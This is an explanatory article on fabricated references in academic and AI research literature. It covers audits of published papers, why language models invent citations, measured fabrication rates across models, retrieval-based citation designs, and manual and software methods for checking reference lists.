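# Fabricated references and the reliability of the AI research literature

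## What counts as a fabricated reference

A fabricated reference is an entry in a reference list for a work that does not exist. Many researchers call it a "hallucinated citation", because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce such entries when asked for sources. People also produced them before chatbots existed, by misremembering a title or copying a garbled entry from someone else's list. Since 2023, auditors have found growing numbers of fabricated references in published papers, including papers about AI.

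One of them is in *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* by Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2025), a survey of research on code-switching, the mixing of two or more languages in one sentence. A version of its reference list has an entry for a 2024 paper on a method called REPE. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, audited the reference lists of 50 surveys about language models and traced this entry to a real paper, *Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners* by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024). The venues in the comparison below, ACL and EMNLP, are two large conferences on language processing. The Association for Computational Linguistics publishes the proceedings of both.

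| Field | Entry in the survey | Real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling | Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners, with a subtitle ending in "Representation-Level and Prediction-Level Alignment" |
| Authors | Yuhang Zhang, Yubo Chen, Jun Zhao, Kang Liu | Zhihong Zhu, Xuxin Cheng, Zhanpeng Chen, Xianwei Zhuang, Zhiqi Huang, Yuexian Zou |
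| Venue | EMNLP 2024, Miami | ACL 2024 (short papers), Bangkok |
| Pages | 7423–7438 | 153–160 |
| DOI | Right form for EMNLP, wrong for this paper | Ends in "acl-short.15" |
| Year | 2024 | 2024 |

Only the year, the publisher and the general subject are correct. The real authors introduce the abbreviation REPE in their abstract but don't use it in their title. The surname Chen appears in both author lists but belongs to different people. The page range implies a sixteen-page article, twice the length of the real one. Someone skimming the list wouldn't notice these errors, and a search for "REPE" turns up a real method. Another version of the survey, which covers 327 papers instead of 308, does not include the entry.

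### What a reference is for

A reference lets readers find the evidence for a claim, gives credit, and helps later researchers trace how an idea developed. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026), an audit of papers on computing education, adds that references also serve as data, which analysts use to study how a field develops and systematic reviewers use to gather the work on a question.

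An identifier is a code that points to one work. The best known is the DOI (digital object identifier). A publisher registers it, and a central service sends anyone who enters it to the work's current address. The opening digits show who registered the code, so every DOI from the Association for Computational Linguistics can begin with 10.18653. arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their papers, gives each paper its own number, and PubMed does the same for biomedical articles. Software can test an identifier quickly, but a working code may lead to the wrong paper, and a real paper may have a code that fails. For example, the Association for Computing Machinery displays some codes beginning 10.5555 that look like DOIs but never resolve, because nobody registered them.

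Scholarly indexes are searchable databases of publications, such as Crossref, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar. Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that an index that counts citations collects a set of publications, extracts the entries from their reference lists, matches each entry to a record it already holds, and adds up the matches. Matching is the hard step because authors abbreviate journal names, vary initials and make typing errors. Indexes are also incomplete. İlter's software could not find 19 genuine works in any index it searched, and they would have looked invented if İlter had stopped there.

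Preprint servers such as arXiv make papers public before any journal or conference has accepted them. In peer review, a journal or conference later asks several experts whether it should accept a paper. Neither process reliably catches false references. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, observes that reviewers concentrate on method and argument and rarely check whether every cited work exists. Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classifies 100 fabricated references in papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025 after three to five reviewers had read each paper.

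### Six kinds of fault

The clearest case is a reference to a work that doesn't exist. Denny and colleagues found that a 2025 conference paper cited "Exploring the Motivational Role of LLMs in Programming Education", supposedly from that year's proceedings of SIGCSE, a computing education conference. The proceedings contain no such paper, and web searches didn't find one. Such a reference wastes the time of readers who look it up and, worse, may lead others to believe that somebody has studied the question.

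REPE is a subtler type of fabricated reference, which İlter named the chimeric reference. İlter defines it as an entry whose elements (subject, title, authors, venue, identifier) are each plausible, and some of them taken from real publications, but which together describe a publication that does not exist. For example, one survey cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, under its correct arXiv number but with an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A reader who clicks the number finds a real paper and may well stop checking. REPE's altered title leads away from the real paper, so the reader needs some luck or knowledge of the field to find it. In both cases, the people who did the work lose the credit.

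A metadata error is a less serious fault, in which a reference to a real work gives the wrong year, venue, identifier or spelling. İlter found 41 real works cited with faulty identifiers, and 30 of those identifiers led to other works. In a related error, one survey attributes a *Nature* feature by Chris Stokel-Walker and Richard Van Noorden to "Jo, A." The feature's illustrator is Paweł Jońca, so a program probably picked up his credit by mistake and cut the name short. A reader loses a few minutes to such errors but can usually find the work by its title.

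In an unsupported citation, the work exists and every field of the entry is correct, but the work does not support the claim attributed to it. Denny and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Simon and others, which found that computing education researchers citing work on pass rates did not always represent its conclusions accurately. This may be the most damaging of the six faults for someone relying on the claim, because the reference passes every check and only reading the source exposes the problem. Tay lists the usual forms: authors misread a paper, cite it for a stronger claim than it supports, or use it as evidence about something it never studied.

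An expired link can also make a real paper hard for readers to tell from an invented one. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives the example of a much-cited 2019 OpenAI paper by Alex Ray, Josh Achiam and Dario Amodei on safe exploration, a problem in training AI systems by trial and error. The records in Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar omit Ray, the first author, and the web address that circulates with the citation has expired, although OpenAI still hosts the paper at another address.

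Finally, a reference may lead to a work that its publisher has retracted, which Tay calls a "zombie citation". Springer Nature retracted a book on machine learning after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. Fabricated references in the book thus turned other people's correct references to it into references to a retracted work. The book is real, and readers who don't know it was retracted will still trust it.

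### Where auditors draw the line

Everyone who audits reference lists counts a wholly invented work as fabricated. They disagree about less extreme cases, and the definition they choose can change the number of fabricated references they count by a factor of ten or more.

The computing education audit shows this within a single body of papers. Denny and colleagues counted 30 references that contained "verifiably fabricated" information. They could find no record of the work in 13 of these, and the other 17 attached false authors, and sometimes a false venue or year, to a real title. The team also coded 225 references to real papers as having faulty author lists, most often because names were missing. One entry, for a brain-imaging study of how people write prose and code, omits two of the six authors, Huang and Liu. Denny and colleagues treat an omission like that as an ordinary mistake,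 but it is a hallucination under the classification scheme they adapted, by Li and colleagues. The same reference lists would therefore give a count of 13 if only non-existent works were included, 30 under the team's own rule, and more than 200 if faulty author lists were included too.

Sakai and colleagues used a different definition when they audited conference papers on language processing. They counted a reference if they could find no corresponding work, or if the closest real work differed from the entry in two or more main attributes, such as both its authors and its page range. This rule would pass an entry that Denny and colleagues count as hallucinated. The entry credits "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox, who are all prominent in the field but did not write it. Only the authors are wrong; the title, venue and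 DOI are correct. Sakai and colleagues also stopped checking a paper once they had found one bad reference in it, so their audit counts the papers with bad references but not the bad references themselves.

*CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for testing software that verifies references, uses the broadest definition. It counts a reference as hallucinated if the venue is wrong, if the year is wrong (unless the preprint and the final version explain the difference), or if the identifier is invalid or belongs to another work. By that standard, most of İlter's 41 faulty identifiers would count as fabrications, more than tripling the total from the 13 references that İlter judged fabricated. Tay uses a narrower definition, under which a slightly wrong year does not make a reference a "ghost", because the error usually comes from a defect in the index.

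Some audits have counted any reference that software failed to resolve as fabricated. İlter's first attempt did this and reported that 17% of citations were "phantoms". When İlter reread the same surveys from their source files, the rate of fabricated references was 0.14%. The gap comes more from faulty measurement than from a different definition, but a reader who sees only the headline percentage cannot tell the two apart.

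Even the balance between types depends on the method. Ansari classed 66 of the 100 NeurIPS references as total fabrications, compared with 13 of 30 in computing education. The difference may come from how the references were found, so it is weak evidence that AI researchers' lists contain more total fabrications. Ansari's sample came from GPTZero, a company whose software flags references it cannot verify, and such software is probably more likely to miss a real title with the wrong authors. Denny and colleagues searched for exactly those mismatches. Ansari was also the only coder, and one of the five categories, an invented but plausible title, overlaps heavily with total fabrication.

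Some cases stay doubtful under any rule. İlter counted the distorted Self-Refine entry as fabricated, but classed as altered metadata an entry that changes both the first author's given name and the title of a well-known paper on direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models. The two entries differ in degree, and none of these audits has a principled rule for how much of a reference can be wrong before it stops referring to the real work. There may not be one. For an audit to be usable, the auditors need to state their rule and publish their borderline entries so that others can recount them.

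### Intent and error

In rules on research misconduct, "fabrication" normally means making up data or results. A fabricated reference is simply a reference to a work that does not exist, and an honest author can easily include one. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed a non-existent paper, "Distraction-based attack prompts", as a 2024 conference publication, and that more than one real paper had cited it. An author who copied that record into a reference manager and cited it would have included a fabricated reference without using a chatbot.

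Some such references seem to predate chatbots. Tay examined one with 43 citations in Google Scholar, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Tay adds that the citing papers were of very poor quality and their dates may be wrong, so the case is weak evidence. Still, the human habits that could produce such a reference are well documented. Tay cites Simkin and Roychowdhury's 2003 estimate that only about a fifth of citing authors had read the paper they cited.

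A reference entry alone does not show how it originated. İlter noticed the same two invented co-authors attached to different papers in one survey, and stock names such as "Smith, George" and "Johnson, Peter" in another. These patterns make a series of independent human errors less likely, but İlter does not name a cause. Ansari is less careful and describes the entries in terms of "deception" and "strategic" blending, which imply a motive that a bibliography cannot show.

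A fabricated reference shows that nobody checked the entry against its source before publication. If the work is wholly invented, nobody can have read it either. That is a good reason to look harder at the rest of the paper, and İlter's results support doing so. Of the two surveys with the most fabricated references, one also had the most faulty identifiers, and the other had the most entries that only partly matched real works.

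A fabricated reference is a poor reason to conclude that a paper's results are wrong. If a team measures the accuracy of a new method and cites one non-existent paper in its introduction, deleting that citation doesn't change the measurements. Sakai and colleagues take this view of the papers they identified, noting that reviewers accepted them for their substantive contributions. They recommend corrections instead of penalties, at least where only a few references are bad.

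Their leniency suits experimental work better than other kinds of writing. If authors took a figure or premise from the missing source, any claim based on it has no support until someone finds another source. In a survey, the cited works are the subject matter, so each fabricated entry is an error in the content. İlter judged seven of the 336 references in the code-switching survey to be fabricated. Most of the survey is still usable, but readers have reason to look up any entry before relying on it. The problem was much worse in Springer Nature's retracted book. More than half of its references were unverifiable, and the publisher declared that it no longer had confidence in the book's reliability.

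## How language models come to invent references

A language model working without a search tool generates references from a very large set of numerical weights rather than by consulting a catalogue of publications. Developers adjust these weights by training the model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across a corpus of books, papers and web pages. When someone asks for a source, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the software picks one of the likelier ones, and the process repeats until the reference is complete.

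### One field after another

Take an entry that begins with its authors. Surnames common in the field get high probabilities. Once a surname is on the page, certain co-authors and title words become likelier, the title then favours certain journals, and so on down to the identifier. The probability of the whole entry is a product:

P(authors) × P(title | authors) × P(venue | authors, title) × P(year | authors, title, venue) × P(identifier | all of these)

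The bar means "given", and every factor also depends on the user's request. Each factor reflects how well a field fits what came before it, not whether anybody published the work, so an entry for a paper that doesn't exist can score well at every step.

Invented references can mix correct details with wrong ones. *What has ChatGPT read?* (2023), a study of archaeological references from ChatGPT, examines several. One invented article, credited to DeSilvey and Edensor, pairs volume 36 with the year 2012, which is correct for the journal it names, but its page range seems to come from volume 27. Invented DOIs go wrong in a similar way. The publisher's opening digits are easy to predict, but the characters after them often have no connection with the title. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) checked 33 DOIs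 that OpenAI's GPT-4o had attached to invented works. Twelve did not work, and the other 21 led to real but unrelated articles.

Models rarely give references unless asked. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models questions without requesting sources, and software found no formal reference in any of the 3,030 responses. Naser's conclusion that the request causes the fabrication goes too far, because the control shows when references appear but not why some of them are false.

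### Why famous papers come out right

"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, appears in a vast number of reference lists, nearly always with the same authors, venue and year. After that title, a model gives the name Ashish Vaswani a far higher probability than any other, so the most probable entry is also the true one. A paper that only five others have cited has much less effect on the model's weights, so the model has to construct the reference from the general pattern of references in that field.

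The evidence fits this account well. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Niimi in which accuracy rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in a paper's citation count. Linardon and colleagues saw the same pattern across topics. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, a heavily studied disorder, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) mentions a study by Volk and colleagues that found a rate of only 0.6% on subjects with a broad scientific consensus.

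Language models have particular trouble with recent papers, because few documents had mentioned them when training ended. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for computer science references and sorted the answers by stated publication year. About 28% of the entries dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Naser found that requests for "recent and influential" works produced more failures than requests for "seminal and foundational" ones (74% against 55%). Both figures are well above that study's overall rate of about 42%, so the direction of the difference, which held for all ten models, is more reliable than its size.

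AI papers are posted openly and discussed widely online, which should help models cite them correctly. In Naser's comparison of four fields, language processing and AI had the lowest failure rate (27%, against 50% for structural engineering). But the field moves fast, so its authors mostly want recent work, where fabrication is more likely. Rates also differ a lot within computer science. Xu and colleagues found 29% for computation and language, 57% for artificial intelligence and 62% for computers and society, the arXiv category that holds much of the writing on AI ethics and policy. These averages could easily shift with different prompts, since each prompt named an example paper to steer the model. In the artificial intelligence category, every reference from Grok 4 was invalid, mostly because the model had combined pieces of the example papers.

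Nobody seems to have run such a test on AI consciousness or AI risk specifically. If accuracy depends on how often a work appears in the training corpus, models should cite the well-known books and papers on those subjects correctly and make many more errors with the scattered reports and forum posts.

Frequency also affects which real works models cite. The references that Naser could confirm had median citation counts of roughly 360 to 1,130, depending on the model, while the typical paper in those fields has 50 to 100. Between 77% and 92% were free to read, compared with about half of the literature generally. An author who takes sources from a chatbot and deletes every false one will still have a list tilted towards already prominent work.

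### Errors inside a single entry

A language model can get one part of a reference right, such as the title, and another part wrong, such as the author names. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reason inside the models. The study used 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics, generated by nine openly available models, none of which could search. Author names were wrong most often. When a prompt asked for fifteen references, no model got the authors right in more than 14% of them, while title accuracy ranged from 11% to 40%. The first two entries in a list were the most accurate. Asking for a different citation style made almost no difference, but this result isn't very informative because the models had to return the same five labelled fields whatever the style.

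Larger commercial models have the same weakness. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that among references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, 97% had the correct journal but only 52% had the correct full author list. Typically the first author was right and the co-authors were invented. This is probably because running text names the first author and shortens the rest to "et al.", so the first author's name appears far more often in the training corpus than the co-authors' names.

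Chen and colleagues then examined one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether a given field of a reference, such as its authors or title, was wrong. Each probe scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own field and between 0.46 and 0.59 on the others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that could detect false authors therefore did little better than guessing on false titles. The probes, at least, gave no evidence of a general signal that a paper does not exist. Because they read the activity over the words of a finished entry, their success shows that errors can be detected once written, but not that the model held the information beforehand.

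The team then looked for the individual neurons involved. Neurons are small computing units, and the model has about 1.77 million of them. For each one, the team calculated how much it contributed to its layer's output while the model processed a field, then ran a regression that discards all but the best predictors of error. They repeated this on 20 random subsamples and kept the neurons selected in more than 60% of them: 224 for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs.

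To test whether these neurons cause errors, the team changed the neurons' activity while the model wrote new references. Multiplying the title neurons' activity by four cut title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7%, while switching them off raised it to 82.8%. Switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. Switching off randomly chosen neurons made every field of the references less accurate.

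This is decent evidence that the neurons play some causal part, but suppressing them is far from a fix. Each condition covered about 100 references, so the gain in titles is six or seven entries. Switching off the year and venue neurons lowered accuracy in those fields, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that suppression improves performance "across fields". Amplifying the title neurons also drove author accuracy to zero, so they may matter for writing any coherent reference, not only for getting titles wrong. The neuron work also covers only one model.

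### Whether the same invention comes back

The references that language models invent change from one attempt to the next, so for the most part librarians can't compile a blacklist of them.

Naser ran each prompt three times and found index records for 29% of the references that a model gave only once and 89% of those it repeated. The match rate rose with agreement between models, from 17% for titles given by a single model to 96% for titles given by three or more. Xu and colleagues also found that real references were much more stable than invalid ones across repeated runs, for every model they tested. Invented references vary more because each is one draw from many plausible combinations, whereas a real paper gives the model's probabilities something to converge on.

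Topaz and colleagues tested whether models reproduce fabricated references that have already appeared in print. Of their 69 biomedical passages, 50 had been published with a fabricated reference. The team removed it and asked models to fill the gap. The models often invented a reference, but it almost never matched the published one, with identifiers overlapping in 0.1% of cases. Tay considers and doubts the suggestion that models pick up old phantom references from their training corpora and repeat them. The result supports Tay's doubt, although many of the 50 fabricated references were probably too recent to have been in those corpora.

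Invented references do sometimes repeat, however. *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot gave the same ten invented references for five different fields, changing the titles and source names but not the authors, years or page details. The repeated co-authors that İlter noticed in one survey look like a milder case. Models also base their predictions on earlier text in the conversation, and *HalluHard* (2026), a test built on multi-turn conversations, counts incorrect references from the first answer that return in later ones. Asking again in the same chat is therefore a poor check. Asking in a new chat is better, though about one in nine of Naser's repeated references still had no match.

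Repeating a request in a fresh chat reveals little about whether references are invented if the system can search. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) reports the results of sending the same request ten times to a commercial research agent, a system that runs many searches and writes a report. A typical pair of runs shared only about 1% of all the links that appeared in either. Different searches can find different real pages, so this variation is not evidence that the links were invented.

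### How often models invent references

Walters and Wilder (2023) set the early benchmark in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short student-style papers, then looked up all 636 references. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots to reproduce the results of systematic reviews that people had carried out. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies. Among newer tests, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) comes closest to everyday use because it tested the standard version of the chatbot with questions based on orthopaedic guidelines.

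| Test | Models | Request | Share fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Short papers on 42 topics | 55% and 18% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Six reviews on mental disorders | 19.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models released December 2024 to September 2025 | Lists of references in 40 areas of computer science | 14.2% to 94.9% |
| Naser | Ten models from seven developers | References in four fields | 11.4% to 56.8%, or 9.3% to 23.8% with looser matching |
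| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | ChatGPT-5 | Questions based on orthopaedic guidelines | 7.1% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models released March 2023 to May 2026 | The missing reference in 69 biomedical passages | 10.2% to 98.4% |

The studies in the table differ too much in their tasks and definitions to show a trend over time. Xu and colleagues expected 375,440 references, could extract 331,809, and found half of those invalid. Their prompt required an exact number of references and didn't allow an empty answer, so a model that couldn't produce reliable references had to make some up. Their software compared only titles, so it accepted a real title with false authors and could reject a real title with a few wrong words. They describe all 13 models as state of the art, but some are small, including a 7-billion-parameter model from ByteDance.

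Naser's headline rates are too high. More than half of the references counted as fabricated fell just short of the threshold for a match, and when Naser had a second system check 75 such near-matches, 71 were real. The looser range in the table is the better estimate.

The test by Topaz and colleagues is the most useful for judging newer models. Across all 26 models, 55% of responses were fabricated. Among the five first released in 2026, 35% were fabricated and 32% were correct in every bibliographic field. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of fully correct responses, at 55%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, largely because it declined to give a reference in 52% of its responses. It fabricated 21% of the references it did give. Only one other model declined more than occasionally.

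These figures probably overstate the risk in ordinary writing. Most of the passages originally cited a fabricated reference, so there may have been no real paper that fitted the sentence. The models also could not search, and those released after May 2026 may do better. Still, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a 2026 test on intensive care for neurological patients, found that 27% of the references from a GPT model and 50% of those from Grok described publications that don't exist.

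Larger models do better than smaller ones from the same developer, and newer models usually do better than older ones. In Naser's test, GPT-5-mini was far more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, but Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 was somewhat worse than Haiku 3.5, even with looser matching.

### What changes when a system searches first

A retrieval-based tool searches documents before it writes. That alone does not prevent invention. The best academic tools go further and never let the model write the reference at all. Tay sets out one such design:

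1. The database gives every passage of every document a unique code.
2. A search returns relevant passages with their codes attached.
3. The model writes its answer and puts only a code where a reference should go.
4. An ordinary program confirms that each code belongs to a passage the search returned.
5. The program replaces the code with the reference stored in the database.

If the model garbles a code, step 4 catches the error. The authors, title and year come from a record, so the model does not predict them. Tay cites a 2023 thesis that found no fabricated references from three academic tools, Scopus AI, Elicit and SciSpace.

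*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which thirteen librarians put two requests for medical articles, with follow-ups, to six tools. OpenEvidence, which specialises in medical literature, returned no invented articles. Perplexity, a general search-based chatbot, invented 3% of the articles it returned, Claude 27%, Copilot 42%, Gemini 63% and ChatGPT 70%. The librarians ran the test in August and September 2024, mostly with free versions, so the ranking is a poor guide to the same products now, and the more useful result is the gap between looking references up and recalling them.

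Academic tools still make errors. If the index has the wrong year, so will the reference. A retracted or entirely machine-written paper can have a valid code in the database. Unsupported citations also get through, because step 4 only checks that the passage exists.

General web search offers weaker protection, partly because the model may still write the link or the reference itself. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten search-enabled systems gave as sources. The paper counted a link as hallucinated if the link was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had never saved a copy. Between 3% and 13% of links met that test. For four OpenAI models, none of the dead links had an archived copy, which suggests the models were composing addresses instead of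 copying them from search results.

Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because a real page missing from the archive would count as hallucinated. They report a higher rate for research agents than for simpler search-enabled models, 10.7% against 4.8%. That difference comes entirely from Google's agent, at 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the simpler systems. How consistently a product limits its links to pages it has opened probably matters more than how much it searches.

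Searching the web can also mislead a model, because a search engine returns pages that mention a title, and a mention in a reference list is easy to mistake for the paper itself. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the phantom paper that has 43 citations in Google Scholar. ChatGPT replied that the paper existed and gave as proof a journal page that only cited it. The paid version found a social media post exposing the reference as false, but only with some wordings of the request.

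A setting that is supposed to turn on search may also make no difference. When Xu and colleagues enabled online search and step-by-step reasoning through a third-party service, the average rate of invalid references rose slightly, from 53% to 55%. This result is stronger evidence about the service's settings than about the search products that developers sell.

### Why published papers contain far fewer

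Fabricated references appear to be much less common in the published literature than these rates would suggest. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) covers an audit that Topaz also led, of papers from the first seven weeks of the year. Because each paper has dozens of references, the share of references that are fabricated is lower still. İlter's figure for surveys about language models was 0.14% of references.

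Authors take most references from papers they have read, reference managers and other people's bibliographies, not from a model's recall, and many use chatbots only to polish their prose. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers at the end of 2025 showed signs of such help with writing, yet very few of those papers contain a detectable invented reference. A model's false reference reaches print only if the author used a reference the model recalled, it was wrong, and nobody caught it. If we take the 2026 models' 35% error rate as a rough guide, İlter's 0.14% would result if about one reference in 250 came straight from a model and nobody checked it. People also made bad references before chatbots, so *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) subtracts the earlier level of untraceable references before attributing the rest to models.

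It is harder to say how carefully authors filter out invented references. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, and 87% of those who used AI tools said they always verify references from them. Yet 42% of all respondents admitted to pasting in ready-made reference data without checking it, and respondents had a reason to make themselves look careful.

Filtering by authors should also make published fabrications subtler, on average, than raw chatbot output. An author who clicks on a DOI will discard the reference if the link fails, but may keep it if the link opens some real article. Searching for the title will expose a wholly invented paper but may miss false co-authors on a real one. The many wholly invented papers in Ansari's NeurIPS sample suggest that some authors don't even search for the title.

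## Checking a reference list by hand and with software

Anyone with a web browser can usually find out in a few minutes whether a doubtful reference is real. Software can run similar checks on a whole list much faster, but it also flags some real works. Because fabricated references are rare, these false alarms can easily outnumber the correct flags.

### Six checks by hand

The early checks are quick, and the later ones catch what they miss.

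1. Open the identifier on the DOI, arXiv or PubMed website. If the entry has two identifiers, open both. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a paper on a checking program, warns of entries whose DOI leads to one paper and whose arXiv number leads to another.
2. Compare the title on that page with the title in the entry, word by word. Authors sometimes rename a preprint, so look at its earlier versions before treating a different title as an error.
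3. Search for the exact title in quotation marks, in at least two indexes and a general search engine. Look for a page about the work itself, because a mention in another paper's reference list proves nothing, and some indexes create records from such mentions alone. If the exact title fails, search for its most distinctive words or the name of the method.
4. Compare the whole author list, not only the first name. Initials, missing accents and "et al." are harmless, but a different surname is not.
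5. Find the journal issue or conference proceedings that the entry names, and look for the work in the table of contents.
6. If the work hasn't turned up, decide what its absence proves.

A table of contents gives the best evidence that a paper did not appear in a venue, because the publisher means it to be complete. If an entry cites a conference's 2024 proceedings and their table of contents doesn't list the paper, the entry is wrong as written. The paper may still exist, perhaps in a workshop at the same conference or only as a preprint, so the authors' own publication lists are also worth checking.

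A failed search in an index is much weaker evidence. After two rounds of automatic searching in İlter's audit, 138 references still had no match, but only seven were fabricated. Another 57 were grey literature, such as blog posts, model cards and technical reports, which indexes often omit. A further 56 were real papers, and 13 were real works whose entries the software had misread. The last five were either altered references to real works or cases that İlter could not resolve.

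One entry in the code-switching survey shows why the first check isn't enough. It cites CodeMixBench, a real benchmark, under the correct arXiv number of a preprint by Sheokand and Sawant. The number leads to a paper on CodeMixBench, so a program that only tests whether identifiers work would mark the reference as verified. The second check raises a doubt because the title on the page differs from the one in the entry. A search for the cited title finds no matching publication. The fourth check is decisive because the preprint has two authors and the entry adds two more. İlter also lists as false the entry's claim that the paper appeared at ICON, a language processing conference. Although the preprint is real, the four-author conference paper doesn't exist, so İlter counted the reference as fabricated.

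### How software does it, and what goes wrong

*HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes one of the simplest checking programs. It finds the reference list in a PDF, labels the parts of each entry, and compares each title with records from arXiv, the ACL Anthology and the computer science index DBLP. This takes about 7 to 35 seconds per paper on an ordinary laptop. More elaborate programs also look up identifiers, compare authors and search the web. Any step in either kind of program can introduce errors.

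**Extraction.** A PDF records where characters sit on a page, but not which of them form a title. Entries break across columns, and a lost space can join a DOI to the words after it, which was one cause of İlter's mistaken first count. Li, Lin and Ma (2026) measured this problem in *Source or It Didn't Happen* while building a checker called CiteTracer. A parser with fixed rules read 85.6% of author lists correctly, and adding a language model that re-read the text raised this to 98.2%. When the system also used an image of each entry, it read 98.5% of titles correctly and got about one in 67 wrong.

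Checking source files instead of PDFs avoids much of this trouble. Many authors keep their references in BibTeX, a format that stores the title, authors and other fields separately. Li and colleagues tested a program called Hallucinator on both formats. It wrongly flagged 3% of real references in BibTeX files. From PDFs, it returned verdicts on only 579 of 1,015 real references and wrongly flagged 17% of those 579.

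**Identifier lookup.** The program checks a registry to see whether a reference's identifier, such as a DOI, exists and, if well designed, which title it belongs to. Chris Graf, research integrity director at Springer Nature, told Retraction Watch that references often lack DOIs and that simple tools can produce false positives. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found in *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for reference-checking software, that testing DOIs alone caught only 22% of faulty entries.

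**Title matching.** Sakai and colleagues match on titles because authors usually give them in full, while they abbreviate names and venues and leave out identifiers. An exact comparison would reject any title with a typing error, so most programs measure similarity instead. A common measure uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, gives the formula:

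similarity(a, b) = 1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

Here lev(a, b) is the distance, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two strings. Abbonato's program first converts both titles to lowercase and removes everything except letters and digits.

*How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, a technical report by Shmatko and Esau from the company GPTZero, includes two pairs of book titles that show how similarity scores can mislead. "The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo" is a real novel, and "The Girl with the Golden Tattoo" is not the same book. Each title has 26 letters, and turning "dragon" into "golden" takes five substitutions, so the similarity is 1 − 5/26, or 0.81. "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone" and "Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone" are the British and American titles of one book. They are eight edits apart and the longer has 34 letters, so their similarity is 1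 − 8/34, or 0.76. The wrong title scores higher than the genuine variant, so no threshold can handle both pairs correctly.

HalluCiteChecker accepts a title similarity of 0.9, which lets an 80-character title differ by eight characters, enough to replace a short word. İlter accepted 0.85 but also required every substantive word of five or more letters to have a close counterpart. İlter treated scores between 0.5 and 0.85 as partial matches. Eight of the 13 fabricated references were among the 277 in that range, so a program that dismisses partial matches as small discrepancies would have missed them.

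Abbonato notes that Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications. Programs therefore search several indexes, and their accuracy depends heavily on how they combine the results. Kim and colleagues looked up the same entries in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv and compared two rules. Flagging an entry when at least one index had no match caught 84% of faulty references but also flagged 73% of real ones. Requiring all three to have no match reduced the share of real references flagged to 5%, but caught only 25% of faulty ones, because many of those had a real title with other details wrong.

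An index may also fail to respond. Semantic Scholar refused every request from Kim and colleagues during their evaluation, and DBLP refused İlter's. A program that records such a failure as "not found" can flag a real paper as fabricated, so İlter's program had a separate outcome for references it could not check.

Comparing authors should expose chimeric references, but the software has to find the right paper first. In İlter's audit, the comparison caught only two of the nine chimeric references. Five had titles so altered that the search never found the real work, and the software treated the remaining two as the same authors' work under a different title.

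Author checks also raise false alarms. The published algorithm for CheckIfExist treats an author as suspect if any of its three indexes omits that person, so one incomplete record can make a real co-author look invented. Russinovich's *RefChecker*, the documentation for another program, includes a sample report on "Attention Is All You Need" that marks "Minh-Thang Luong" as an error because the index lists the same person as "Thang Luong".

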